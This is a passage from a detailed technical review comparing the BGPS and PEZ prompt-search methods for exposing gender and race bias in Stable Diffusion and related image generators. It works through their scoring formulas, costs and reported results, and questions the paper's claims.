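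The equation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because $P(T \mid I)$ already includes $P(T)$ as a factor. Suppose an ordinary sentence and a jumble of fragments are equally good at producing the picture, but the sentence is a million times more likely as text. Given the picture, the sentence is also a million times more likely to have been the prompt. Dividing by $P(T)$ cancels that factor, so the two prompts score the same.

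Unguided inversion therefore neither penalises nor rewards unlikely text. It still produces odd prompts because nearly all possible token sequences are gibberish, so if a score ignores fluency, the best-scoring sequence will probably be gibberish too.

Unlikely text can score higher indirectly, because a detailed description usually specifies a picture better than a vague one and is also less probable. "A three-legged dachshund on a red rug" may score higher than "a dog" for this reason. But both are good English, so this effect doesn't explain word fragments.

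Kim and colleagues tested a version of their method that chose tokens with CLIP alone. Its prompts matched the pictures better than those of the full method, scoring 0.768 against 0.735, but were less like the prompts people had written for the same pictures. The language model therefore makes the text more natural but somewhat less accurate. The unguided search may have rewarded unlikely text or just ignored how unlikely it was, since either would give this result.

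The researcher has to choose $\alpha$, because the language-model term $P(T)$ is an added preference for ordinary text and no theorem fixes how strong it should be. With $\alpha = 1$, the product is proportional to $P(T \mid I)$, so the search looks for the most probable prompt given the picture. If inversion rewarded unlikely text, multiplying by $P(T)$ would only cancel that distortion, and $\alpha$ would have a natural value.

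### From matching a picture to exposing a bias

BGPS keeps this structure and replaces the target picture with a target group. As before, $A$ is the group that the classifier assigns and $a$ is the target. Plitsis and colleagues start from the joint probability of a prompt and an outcome, $P(A = a \mid s)\,P(s)$, take logarithms, and add a guidance weight $\lambda$:

$$J(s) = \log P(s) + \lambda \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(A = a \mid s, \text{noise}_i)\right)$$

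The first term is the language model's log-probability for the prompt. The second is the log of the classifier's average probability for the target group over $K$ random noise samples.

With $\lambda = 1$, the formula would pick the most likely prompt given that the picture shows a man, and the classifier would hardly affect the choice. If a prompt starts from an even split, raising the probability of a man to 1 adds only ln 2 to the score, or about 0.69 nats, where one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. Replacing a common word with a rarer one can easily lower the prompt's log-probability by several nats. Plitsis and colleagues therefore use weights of 10 and 100.

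The paper's formula and step-by-step algorithm both take the logarithm of the average probability, but its list of settings mentions averaging the log-probabilities. The results can differ considerably because a single unusual picture can pull the average of the logs down much further. If nine samples give 0.9 and one gives 0.01, the log of the average is −0.21, while the average of the logs is −0.56.

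$P(s)$ is the probability of a prompt given an instruction. By default, the language model is Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model. For a gender search, the instruction is to write a one-sentence prompt that will produce a photo of a person, with the added line "Do not mention the person's gender or use gendered pronouns." The instruction for a race search rules out mentioning race or ethnicity, and the one for an age search rules out mentioning age. None of these instructions mentions bias or the target group (men or women, in a gender search), so only the classifier steers the search towards that group.

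The program also writes the opening of the answer, and the language model continues from there. For occupations, the opening is "A photo of a person working as a". Other openings, such as "A photo of a person with a", lead to prompts about objects, places or activities.

The instruction forbids gendered pronouns but not first names, although the version for pictures of several people does forbid names. It affects the search only through $P(s)$, so a forbidden word should become less likely, but the search can still choose it if the classifier term rises enough to compensate.

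### Reading the attribute before the picture is finished

Visually Guided Decoding scores prompts with CLIP to avoid running the image generator. A bias search can't safely do the same, because CLIP's associations may differ from the generator's. Debiasing the generator increases that difference. DiffLens, for example, changes activations inside the denoising network, but a separate CLIP model's score for each prompt would stay the same.

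BGPS therefore stops the generator halfway through denoising, when the network's middle layer already contains enough information for a simple classifier to estimate the person's gender or race. This avoids running the remaining denoising steps and decoding the image into pixels. In a summary for general readers, Plitsis and colleagues describe the classifiers as "detector" networks that predict the attribute before the generator has drawn anything.

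Each classifier is linear: it multiplies every activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results for each group, and converts the totals into probabilities. *Balancing Act* (2024) describes how to train one. An ordinary image classifier first labels photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The linear classifier then learns to predict those labels from the middle-layer activations, taking into account how far denoising has progressed. It can inherit the image classifier's mistakes.

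BGPS reuses classifiers that Shi and colleagues trained for DiffLens, with a separate one for each denoising step. The gender classifiers distinguish male and female, and the race classifiers distinguish White, Black, Asian and Indian. To evaluate the prompts, Plitsis and colleagues generate complete pictures and label them with different classifiers, trained by Shen and colleagues. This guards against prompts that affect the internal classifiers' output but not the visible person.

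The exact stopping point seems to matter little. Plitsis and colleagues normally read the activations after 25 of the 50 denoising steps, but when they tried points from step 10 to step 45, the strength of the bias and the naturalness of the text barely changed.

### One decoding step

Suppose the search is looking for prompts that produce images of men and already has ten partial prompts, including "A photo of a person working as a scientist". The standard settings are ten beams ($B = 10$), an expansion factor of ten ($E = 10$) and ten noise samples ($K = 10$). To add one token, the program does the following.

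1. **Expand.** The language model calculates next-token probabilities for all ten beams. The program lists the 200 most likely continuations and draws 100 of them at random.
2. **Generate.** For each of the 100 texts, the image generator starts from ten different noise samples and denoises each one halfway.
3. **Classify.** The program reads the middle-layer activations, and the linear classifier gives the probability of a man for each of the 1,000 samples.
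4. **Score.** For each text, the program averages its ten probabilities, takes the logarithm, multiplies by $\lambda$, and adds the language model's log-probability for the whole text.
5. **Prune.** The ten texts with the highest scores become the beams for the next step.

When one of the surviving texts ends its sentence, the program sets it aside and continues with one fewer beam. The search stops when every beam has ended or reached 20 tokens, and the program returns the highest-scoring text from all the beams, including those set aside earlier. The limit can cut a sentence short, as in one published prompt that describes a "Garden Statue Sculptor" who is "holding a chisel and".

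The invented numbers below show how the weight affects the pruning. Each of the three continuations of "scientist" is less likely as text and more strongly male than the one before.

| Next word | log P(s) | Average probability of a man | Score, λ = 10 | Score, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | −6.0 | 0.65 | −10.3 | −49.1 |
| with | −7.5 | 0.70 | −11.1 | −43.2 |
| focusing | −10.0 | 0.90 | −11.1 | −20.5 |

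At a weight of 10, the most common word ranks first by a small margin, and all three may well remain among the ten beams. At 100, "focusing" is so far ahead that the other two will stay only if the remaining candidates are weak.

Unlike PEZ, which can replace any token at any time, BGPS can't go back and change a token in a beam. It also has to score unfinished text, including candidates that end in half a word, which the image generator still has to interpret. If a word produces images of men only in combination with a later phrase, BGPS may drop the word before adding the phrase. Keeping ten beams reduces the risk of losing good candidates but doesn't eliminate it.

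The score also favours short prompts, since every additional token lowers $\log P(s)$ and the formula doesn't correct for length. If each token lowers it by two nats, five more tokens lower it by ten. At a weight of 10, the classifier term can't offset this even if the classifier moves from an even split to certainty, which adds 6.9. The language model limits the problem somewhat, because it rarely ends a prompt mid-sentence.

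### Random sampling and the first token

Ordinary beam search is not random, so it would return the same prompt every time. Plitsis and colleagues want 100 different prompts from each experiment, so they add randomness in two places.

From the second token onwards, the program draws 100 candidates at random from a list of 200. It uses a temperature of 10, which means it divides the log-probabilities by ten before sampling. If the language model makes one continuation 100 times likelier than another, the program is then only about 1.6 times likelier to draw it. The language model's probabilities therefore determine which continuations reach the list and count again in the score, but have little influence on the draw.

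The program chooses the first token differently from the rest because it strongly affects everything that follows. After "working as a", the first token usually begins the name of a job or a description of the worker. The program draws 100 first tokens from the language model's full distribution, including unlikely ones, and keeps the ten that score best. If it always took the most likely tokens, every search would begin with the same few jobs.

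Sampling from the full distribution sometimes produces a token that doesn't fit. Among the published prompts that mostly produce Black people, one describes a person "working as apicker in a ripe orchard" and another "adeprecated teacher". In both cases, the token after "a" seems to have lacked a leading space, and later steps could not add it.

The randomness produces varied prompts. In prompts from Mistral alone, 62% of two-word sequences were distinct. BGPS reached 63% at a weight of 10 and 71% at 100, so the classifier didn't make the search repeat a few effective phrases. But each returned prompt is only the best that one random search found, so a more strongly biased prompt could exist, even among texts to which the language model assigns high probability.

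### How much unlikely text the guidance weight allows

Since both terms are logarithms, it is easy to calculate how much less likely a prompt can be and still win. Suppose a change of wording raises the classifier's average probability from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The classifier term then rises by

$$\lambda \log\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

and the new wording wins as long as its log-probability as text falls by less than this.

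An increase from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 5.9 nats to a prompt's score at a weight of 10 and 59 nats at a weight of 100. The biased prompt can therefore be about 360 times less likely than the balanced one at the lower weight, or about 3 × 10²⁵ times less likely at the higher weight, and still score the same.

These factors apply to the whole prompt, so they look more extreme than they are. Perplexity spreads the cost over all $N$ tokens:

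$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\log P(s)\right)$$

For two prompts of the same length, the largest increase in perplexity that the classifier term can offset is therefore a factor of

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{\lambda/N}$$

The table gives this factor for prompts of 20 tokens, the longest that BGPS writes.

| Change in probability | Gain at λ = 10 | Perplexity factor | Gain at λ = 100 | Perplexity factor |
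|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 5.9 nats | 1.3 | 59 nats | 19 |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 11 nats | 1.7 | 110 nats | 243 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 1.0 nats | 1.05 | 9.5 nats | 1.6 |

With a weight of 10, a prompt that raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9 can beat a balanced prompt with a perplexity of 50 only if its perplexity is below about 67. With a weight of 100, the limit is about 945. The lower weight therefore allows slightly unusual wording, while the higher one could in principle allow text that hardly reads as English. Shorter prompts have looser limits. At ten tokens, the factors in the first row become 1.8 and about 360.

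The logarithm also makes a gain in probability count for more when the probability is low. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 adds almost twice as much to the score as raising it from 0.5 to 0.9, so the search can use less likely wording when the generator is biased against the target group. With a weight of 10, raising the probability above 0.9 adds little to a prompt's score.

Real prompts should usually stay well below these upper limits, because beam search may find wording that is both biased and natural, and because after the first token it can choose only from the 200 most likely continuations, regardless of the weight. The figures also refer to perplexity under the model used for the search, while Plitsis and colleagues evaluate the finished prompts with a different language model, GPT-2, whose perplexities may not change by the same factor.

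A high weight also magnifies chance differences between noise samples. If a prompt produces men half the time and the classifier is nearly certain about each sample, the average over ten samples has a standard error of about 0.16. Overestimating the probability as 0.66 adds 2.8 nats to the prompt's score at a weight of 10 but 28 nats at 100, so with 100 candidates at each step, some will survive by luck. New noise samples at the next step correct part of the error. At the higher weight, averaging over ten noise samples instead of using one raised the final male share from 0.85 to 0.92, but 15 or 20 samples brought no further increase.

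### Cost and access

Plitsis and colleagues calculate that generating one prompt takes 20,000 passes through the denoising network (10 beams × 10 continuations × 10 noise samples × 20 tokens). This takes about 2.4 minutes on an Nvidia H100 data-centre chip, so the 100 prompts of one experiment take about four hours. BGPS is therefore much slower than Visually Guided Decoding, which needs only CLIP and a language model.

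The paper's step-by-step algorithm requires about 26 times as many network passes as its section on running time counts. That section's figure of 20,000 allows one pass for each combination of text and noise sample. In the algorithm, each combination goes through 25 denoising steps and then another pass to obtain the activations, for a total of about 520,000 passes per prompt. Finishing those in the reported 2.4 minutes would take about 3,600 passes per second, more than an H100 can manage for a network of this size. The reported time fits the lower count, which requires about 140 passes per second.

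This affects the amount of compute needed and may also affect what the classifier detects. In the algorithm, the candidate prompt shapes the picture from the first denoising step, as in normal use. With only one pass per sample, the prompt could affect the activations only during that pass, and the classifier might miss part of its influence. Anyone who wants to reproduce BGPS would have to check which version the experiments used.

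To run BGPS, an auditor needs to read the generator's internal activations but doesn't need gradients. Plitsis and colleagues call this grey-box access. PEZ needs gradients through both the denoising network and the text encoder, which takes more memory. For an open model such as Stable Diffusion, the difference is mainly a matter of convenience, because anyone who can download the weights can compute both activations and gradients. It would matter more if a company let outside auditors read activations without giving them the weights.

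Every new generator also requires new classifiers. Plitsis and colleagues trained gender classifiers for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. The newer Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are built as a series of similar transformer blocks and have no narrow middle layer. For these models, they used activations from the middle block, averaged over the parts of the picture. The search also requires a language model with accessible token probabilities, but several open ones work. Plitsis and colleagues used Mistral, Qwen3 8B and the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B.

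Commercial image services normally return only finished pictures. An auditor could still use the same beam search by running an ordinary image classifier on each picture, but at the standard settings this would require generating up to 20,000 pictures for every prompt.

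## Which method produces more skewed images

BGPS skews images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 further towards the target group than PEZ does, but PEZ generally skews them further on the two debiased versions. Both results come from Plitsis and colleagues, who adapted PEZ, originally a tool for matching images, to find bias.

### Turning PEZ into a bias search

The adaptation follows earlier red-teaming work on image generators. It keeps the starting prompt fixed and changes only a few tokens inserted near the end.

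1. Insert $k$ soft tokens into the starting prompt.
2. Project each of them to the nearest real token, leaving out the special markers in the vocabulary.
3. Run the whole prompt through the text encoder, then run the denoising network for a single step at a fixed point in the process.
4. Read the network's middle-layer activations with a linear classifier, which gives a probability for each group.
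5. Compute the loss and send its gradient back through the denoising network and the text encoder to the soft tokens. Nothing else changes.
6. Repeat from step 2, keep the tokens with the lowest loss so far, and return them at the end.

The loss is the cross-entropy for the target group $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}(P') = -\log P(A = a \mid P')$$

A user who wants to target gender and race together adds the two losses.

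PEZ and BGPS optimise almost the same quantity. If the BGPS score had no language-model term and used one noise sample instead of ten, maximising it would be the same as minimising the PEZ loss. Both searches also apply the same kind of classifier to the same layer. They differ in which prompts they can reach and in how much of the image generation they run before scoring a prompt.

The loss also affects when the search runs out of steam. With two groups and classifier weights $w_a$ and $w_b$, the gradient with respect to the activations $h$ is

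$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = -\big(1 - P(A=a)\big)\,(w_a - w_b)$$

When the classifier gives the target group a probability of 0.99, this gradient is 50 times smaller than at an even split. Some optimisers rescale small gradients, but the loss can barely fall any further. PEZ can therefore settle on a prompt based on one denoising step, even if the finished images would be mixed.

### How the test worked

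Plitsis and colleagues ran both methods separately on each generator. For each target group, each method produced 100 prompts, and the generator made ten pictures from each prompt. They then labelled the pictures with image classifiers that Shen and colleagues had trained, and reported the average target share with a 95% confidence interval.

The race classifier's "white" category includes people who look Middle Eastern or Latino, because Shen and colleagues merged the finer categories of their training data into four. The internal classifier that steers the searches has a class simply called White. A white target share therefore covers a somewhat broader group than the searches were meant to target.

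Some pictures were evidently left out of the counts, because the published prompts have male shares such as 0.8889 (eight out of nine) and 0.875 (seven out of eight). The program most likely found no usable face in the omitted pictures.

Whole prompts must have dropped out too. For PEZ prompts aimed at women on the fine-tuned version, the average share is 0.62, with an interval of ±0.12. Shares lie between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.62 allows a standard deviation of at most 0.49, and 100 prompts would give an interval of at most ±0.10. By the usual formula, an interval of ±0.12 means that at most about 70 prompts were counted. The rest may have been dropped because prompts full of word fragments often failed to produce a face.

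Another possible reason is that, according to the version of the paper published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, prompts that revealed the attribute were removed before scoring. PEZ's figures can't all have been calculated this way, because in two of the tests for women, all of its prompts revealed the gender and removing them would have left nothing to score.

### The target shares

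The table shows the average target share for PEZ and for BGPS at whichever guidance weight, 10 or 100, worked better. The language model is Mistral 7B. "Job list" means the fixed occupation prompts from Shen and colleagues. The figures come from the paper's earlier version, dated December 2025.

| Target | Generator | Job list | PEZ | BGPS | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Original | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.92 | BGPS by 0.12 |
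| Men | Fine-tuned | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.79 | BGPS by 0.01 |
| Men | DiffLens | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.70 | PEZ by 0.14 |
| Women | Original | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.67 | BGPS by 0.10 |
| Women | Fine-tuned | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.45 | PEZ by 0.17 |
| Women | DiffLens | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.69 | PEZ by 0.06 |
| White | Original | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.82 | BGPS by 0.06 |
| White | Fine-tuned | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.41 | PEZ by 0.18 |
| White | DiffLens | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.60 | PEZ by 0.05 |
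| Black | Original | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.32 | BGPS by 0.28 |
| Black | Fine-tuned | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.19 | PEZ by 0.08 |
| Black | DiffLens | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.24 | PEZ by 0.33 |

The ICML version has slightly lower BGPS figures for the original model, 0.91 for men and 0.27 for black people. In that version, PEZ leads in all eight tests on the debiased generators, including the test for men on the fine-tuned generator, where the earlier figures are nearly tied.

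Several of these leads could be chance. The error of a difference combines the errors of both figures. For men on the original model it is $\sqrt{0.07^2 + 0.03^2}$, or about 0.08, so the lead of 0.12 is clear. BGPS's lead for black people on the original model is also clear, but those for women and white people are not. On the debiased versions, PEZ is well ahead for men and black people with DiffLens, and for women and white people with fine-tuning. Its other leads are near or within the margin of error.

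BGPS's success on the original model depended on the higher guidance weight. At the lower weight of 10, its target share was below PEZ's for men (0.76) and women (0.43), equal to PEZ's for white people (0.76), and above PEZ's for black people (0.07 compared with 0.04). An auditor who chose the lower weight to get more ordinary wording would therefore have had no clear advantage over PEZ in target share.

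The pattern for gender doesn't depend much on the language model. Plitsis and colleagues repeated those tests with Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, and BGPS still beat PEZ on the original model, scoring 0.85 for men and about 0.60 for women with both language models. PEZ led on the debiased versions in every repeat, but with Llama, BGPS came within 0.05 of PEZ for men on DiffLens and within 0.01 for women.

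The list of 50 fixed job prompts is a baseline for both searches. PEZ produced more skewed images than the list in every test on the debiased versions, but less skewed images for white and black people on the original model. BGPS beat the list in every test on the original model. On the debiased versions, it did worse than the list for women with fine-tuning and for black people with both debiasing methods, and only matched it for women with DiffLens. Where BGPS did worse, an auditor would have found more of the remaining bias by using the job list.

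### The authors' own summary

The paper states that BGPS prompts "amplify male proportions significantly more than the baselines". That is true for the original model, but BGPS and PEZ are tied on the fine-tuned version, and PEZ leads by 14 points on DiffLens. For women, the paper ranks BGPS second to PEZ. This is correct only for DiffLens, where BGPS ties with the job list for second place. BGPS ranks first on the original model and behind both PEZ and the job list on the fine-tuned version.

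Plitsis and colleagues are more careful in the abstract, where they claim an advantage over gradient search only in how natural the prompts are. In the introduction, they describe the two methods as comparable at detecting bias. That is fair as an average, but it hides that BGPS did best on the generator that had not been debiased, which is the most useful finding for anyone auditing a debiased model.

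### Why the lead changes hands

Plitsis and colleagues don't explain the reversal, so what follows is inference from their figures and from how the methods work.

On the original model, averaging over noise samples may explain much of BGPS's lead. With one sample instead of ten, at a weight of 100, BGPS had a male share of 0.85 and a female share of 0.55. PEZ, whose description mentions no such averaging, scored 0.80 and 0.57. Beam search with a single sample therefore did about as well as gradient search, at least for gender. If PEZ also used the same noise throughout a run, it could have fitted the prompt to that one starting point.

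PEZ did worst with black people on the original model, where its share was 0.04, compared with 0.10 for the job list. Perhaps the search never found tokens that the internal classifier scored highly, or perhaps it did but the finished images didn't match those scores. The classifier's final scores for the PEZ prompts would show which happened, but the paper doesn't give them.

Explicit wording is the most obvious possible explanation for the results on the debiased versions. Almost all of PEZ's gender prompts name or imply the gender. Shen and colleagues trained their version on occupation prompts that leave gender open, with a penalty for other changes to the picture, but did not train it to ignore the word "man". If such words still have most of their effect after debiasing, PEZ would keep most of its target share, while a search that avoids them would lose some.

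This explanation is incomplete, because PEZ also produces more skewed images for race, even though its race prompts name a race far less often. The wording of the rest of the prompt may also matter. Every BGPS prompt in this test begins "A photo of a person working as a", which leads to the named jobs that both debiasing methods were built around. PEZ's strings of fragments are unlike any of those methods' training prompts, so the corrections may not work on them. Testing the debiased models with BGPS prompts about places or hobbies would help to check this, but Plitsis and colleagues ran those prompts only on the original model.

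DiffLens favours a randomly picked group by editing the same layer that guides BGPS. If the classifiers read that layer after the edit, their output partly reflects the random choice, making different prompts harder to tell apart. This could explain why BGPS reached 0.24 for black people at both weights, the same as the language model without guidance. But guidance did work for men on DiffLens, and PEZ reached 0.57 for black people with the same kind of classifier. The explanation would hold only if PEZ's gradient came from a pass without the edit, and the paper doesn't specify whether it did.

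### Whether the contest was fair

BGPS used a language model, which kept its sentences fluent, and instructed it to leave out gender or race. PEZ had no fluency term and no ban on gendered words, and its loss rewarded such words whenever they moved the classifier. These differences favour PEZ when the methods are compared on target share alone. BGPS still achieved a higher target share on the original model, but some of PEZ's success on the debiased versions may come from words that BGPS was told to avoid.

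The same setup puts PEZ at a disadvantage on neutrality and readability, because PEZ was not made to optimize for either. The projection already skips special tokens, so it could easily have skipped gendered words too.

Such a ban might reduce PEZ's target share less than one would expect. Wen and colleagues tried something similar on Midjourney, an image service that had blocked the word "Afghan" because of a copyright problem with a famous photograph of an Afghan girl. PEZ found a prompt without the word that still reproduced the picture, and when they banned more words, it got around those bans too. In a bias search, PEZ might also keep its target share, but by finding rarer names or other indirect ways of implying the gender, which are harder to filter out than "he".

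The tuning was also uneven. Plitsis and colleagues tried BGPS with two guidance weights in the main comparison, and varied the number of noise samples and the stopping point in separate tests. They report no such tests for PEZ, nor do they give its number of inserted tokens, learning rate or number of iterations. The table above gives BGPS a further small advantage because it uses the better of the two BGPS settings, picked after seeing the results.

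The BGPS paper doesn't report a running time for PEZ. The published BGPS algorithm needs about 520,000 passes through the denoising network for each prompt. A PEZ iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, and a backward pass typically takes as much computation as one or two forward passes. The same amount of computation would allow roughly 170,000 to 260,000 PEZ iterations. Wen and colleagues used 3,000 for prompt inversion, so PEZ could have made more than 50 full attempts at each prompt and kept the best. If the BGPS experiments used only one pass per noise sample, as their reported running time suggests, PEZ could still have made two or three attempts. It could also have used the extra computation to average over noise samples.

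The result also depends on the choice of measure. If all 100 prompts counted, PEZ's interval of ±0.07 for men on the original model implies a standard deviation of about 0.36 between prompts. The largest standard deviation possible with an average of 0.80 is 0.40, so most of PEZ's prompts would have produced either nearly all men or nearly none. The standard deviation for BGPS is about 0.15, and its prompts at a weight of 100 almost never produced mostly women.

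An auditor needs to know how many prompts produce a strong skew that persists in new pictures, which an average doesn't show. An average also penalises PEZ for its failed prompts, which an auditor can discard after looking at ten pictures.

### What a matched comparison would need

The cleanest test would give both searches the same objective. PEZ's optional fluency term makes this possible, at least on paper. Dividing the BGPS score by $-(1+\lambda)$ turns it into a loss:

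$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\big(-\log \bar p\,\big) + \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\big(-\log P(s)\big)$$

where $\bar p$ is the classifier's average probability for the target group. This is PEZ's loss with fluency, if the fluency weight is

$$\mu = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

and the fluency loss adds up the tokens' log-probabilities instead of averaging them. A BGPS weight of 10 corresponds to a fluency weight of about 0.09, and a weight of 100 to about 0.01. The 0.003 that Wen and colleagues mostly used would correspond to a BGPS weight of about 330. With matching weights and the same language model, any remaining difference in results would come from the search itself.

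To compare the methods fairly, experimenters would need to translate between CLIP's tokens and the language model's. They would also have to give both methods the same opening words, maximum prompt length, number of noise samples and computing time, and stop the generator at the same point. A shared list of forbidden words would hold both methods to the same neutrality rule, though someone would still have to check the finished prompts for names and other hints. Choosing the settings on one set of prompts and scoring a new set would remove the advantage of picking the best results afterwards.

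Rerunning PEZ with ten noise samples would show whether BGPS still leads on the original model with better scoring, and removing gendered words would show whether PEZ still leads on the debiased versions without them.

### Newer generators and later work

Plitsis and colleagues didn't run PEZ on the newer generators, so the evidence for the reversal comes only from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its two altered versions. BGPS also skews images on the newer generators, to varying degrees. On SDXL, its strongest setting reached a share of 0.93 for men and 0.80 for women, compared with 0.61 and 0.39 for the job list. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 it reached 0.82 for men but only 0.44 for women, so even prompts written to produce women gave a majority of men.

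PEZ might do better or worse on these models. SDXL combines two text encoders with separate embeddings, so a gradient search would need a way to optimize one set of tokens for both.

No later study appears to have compared the two methods again. In December 2025, Cohen, Spingarn-Eliezer and colleagues introduced a third automatic method for finding bias, MineTheGap, which uses a genetic algorithm to refine a pool of prompts over many rounds. They look for lack of variety in general as well as social bias, so a prompt can also count as biased if its images all show the same reading of an ambiguous description.

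## Whether the prompt gives the attribute away

PEZ's lead on the debiased generators means little if its prompts simply specify the group that appears in the images. When a prompt contains the word "woman" and the images show women, they match the prompt and aren't evidence of bias. Counting them as bias would give the worst score to the generator that follows prompts most accurately.

*DIMCIM* (2025), a framework for measuring variety in generated pictures, has a Does-It score for whether a generator varies an attribute that the prompt leaves open, and a separate Can-It score for whether it produces the attribute on request. One older diffusion model drew refrigerators in few colours by default but produced other colours when asked. A bias search is meant to find prompts that leave an attribute open but get little variety in it, whereas a prompt that names the attribute only tests Can-It.

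Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, treat what a description leaves out as a source of risk. They suggest that a generator could respond with a varied set of pictures or with ambiguous ones. Both responses make sense only if the prompt leaves the attribute unspecified.

### How often the prompts reveal it

Plitsis and colleagues used a language model to help find prompts that state or imply the attribute, so the rates depend partly on that model's output. The table gives the percentage of such prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its two debiased versions, with Mistral 7B as the language model for BGPS.

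| Target | Method | Original | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | PEZ | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Men | BGPS, λ = 10 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Men | BGPS, λ = 100 | 17 | 22 | 10 |
| White | PEZ | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| White | BGPS, λ = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | BGPS, λ = 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black | PEZ | 30 | 10 | 45 |
| Black | BGPS, λ = 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Black | BGPS, λ = 100 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

The results for women are similar to those for men. At least 93% of PEZ's prompts revealed the gender in each of the three tests, and in two of them every prompt did.

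Plitsis and colleagues conclude that PEZ is mostly useful for attacking a generator and not for finding bias in practice. The gender results support this conclusion, but the race results support it less strongly, since 85 to 96% of the prompts aimed at white people passed the check.

BGPS's prompts also reveal the gender more often on some other generators. On SDXL at a weight of 100, 12% of the prompts aimed at men and 22% of those aimed at women revealed the gender, and at 200 the figure for women rose to 33%. Even at the low weight of 10, 16% of prompts revealed the gender on Stable Diffusion 3.5, and 5 to 7% did on Flux.

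### Why a search drifts towards explicit words

PEZ can change only a few tokens, and its loss depends only on the classifier's output, so the most direct way to lower the loss is to name the gender. Captions containing "woman" usually accompany pictures of women, so that word changes the generated images, and therefore the classifier's output, more reliably than any hint about clothes or mood.

PEZ prompts reveal race much less often than gender, perhaps because English has fewer words that indicate it. Pronouns, titles, family words and thousands of first names can all indicate gender. The most common words for race, "white" and "black", are also colours, so they may change the colour of the person's shirt instead of the person's race.

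In BGPS, the instruction not to mention gender gives only limited protection. Suppose a gendered word would raise the classifier's probability from 0.5 to 0.99. At a weight of 10, this adds 6.8 nats to the score, so the word scores higher than the neutral alternative unless it is more than about 900 times less likely. At a weight of 100, the ratio is about 5 × 10²⁹, and the instruction has practically no effect on the scoring.

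Yet most prompts at that weight don't reveal the gender, probably because a language model that follows its instruction will often not include gendered words in its 200 most likely continuations. The first token doesn't come from that list, so it can still be gendered.

The same arithmetic predicts more revealing prompts when the generator tends not to produce the target. If the target share starts at 0.3 instead of 0.5, a gendered word can be about 150,000 times less likely than a neutral one and still score higher at a weight of 10. The results mostly fit this prediction. The rate of revealing prompts is higher for women than for men on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 2.1, and higher for black than for white people on the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. DeepFloyd IF, another open generator, is an exception. At a weight of 300, only 3% of its prompts for women were revealing, compared with 5% for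 men. Its prompts for men still reached a target share of 0.91, so a strong skew doesn't require explicit words.

How often prompts name the gender also depends on the language model. In the December 2025 tests without the classifier, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B named it in at most 1% of prompts, so both models can follow the instruction not to, and the guidance makes them break it. At a guidance weight of 100, Qwen's rates for men were 15, 8 and 12% on the three generators, somewhat lower overall than Mistral's. Llama 3.2 1B, by far the smallest model, named the gender most often. A small model probably follows the ban less reliably, which leaves more gendered words among the candidates. But the three models come from different companies and differ in training as well as size, so the test can't isolate the effect of size.

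### Whether the scores include revealing prompts

The ICML version describes removing prompts that reveal the attribute, but that step can't apply to PEZ's tests for women and probably doesn't apply to PEZ's other tests. PEZ's shares are the same as in the earlier version, which reports how often prompts reveal the attribute but doesn't describe removing them, so the shares almost certainly include those prompts.

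The BGPS figures are harder to interpret, since some did change. For black people on the original model, the target share at a weight of 100 fell from 0.32 to 0.27. Removing the 10% of prompts that revealed the attribute could explain that fall, but not the rise in average perplexity from 108 to 148, because dropping ten prompts out of 100 could raise an average of 108 to 120 at most. Plitsis and colleagues must have produced new prompts for this test or changed the calculation in some other way. If they did filter BGPS and not PEZ, the ICML comparison gives PEZ an advantage.

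It is possible to work out how much the revealing prompts could matter. Let $S$ be the target share over all prompts and $r$ the fraction that reveal the attribute. In the extreme case, every revealing prompt produces only the target group. The remaining prompts must then have a share of at least

$$\frac{S - r}{1 - r}$$

This gives no useful limit for PEZ's gender tests. Only six of its 100 prompts for men on the original model were neutral, and a share of 0.80 is possible even if those six produced no men. The race tests are more informative. The table applies the formula to the December 2025 figures for the debiased generators, assuming that all 100 prompts counted.

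| Target | Generator | PEZ, all prompts | PEZ, neutral prompts (minimum) | BGPS, better weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Fine-tuned | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| White | DiffLens | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Black | Fine-tuned | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Black | DiffLens | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Even under this harsh assumption, PEZ still leads for white people on the fine-tuned version, so gradient search found a skew there that BGPS missed, using prompts that didn't name the race in any way the check could detect. PEZ's largest lead, for black people on DiffLens, could come entirely from prompts that reveal the race.

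BGPS's results fall only slightly under the same test. At a weight of 100, its neutral prompts for men must have reached at least 0.90 on the original model (compared with 0.92 for all prompts), 0.73 on the fine-tuned version (compared with 0.79) and 0.67 on DiffLens (compared with 0.70).

The extreme case may underrate PEZ, because its revealing prompts often failed to produce the attribute. If a generator reliably followed them, a set in which every prompt named women would produce far more than 57% women. For black people on the original model, 30% of PEZ's prompts revealed the race, but the share of pictures showing a black person was 0.04, so at most about 13% of the pictures from the revealing prompts can have shown one. Perhaps the check also counted prompts that named the wrong group, or a gendered word stuck between fragments had little effect on the text encoder's output.

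### Cues that a filter can miss

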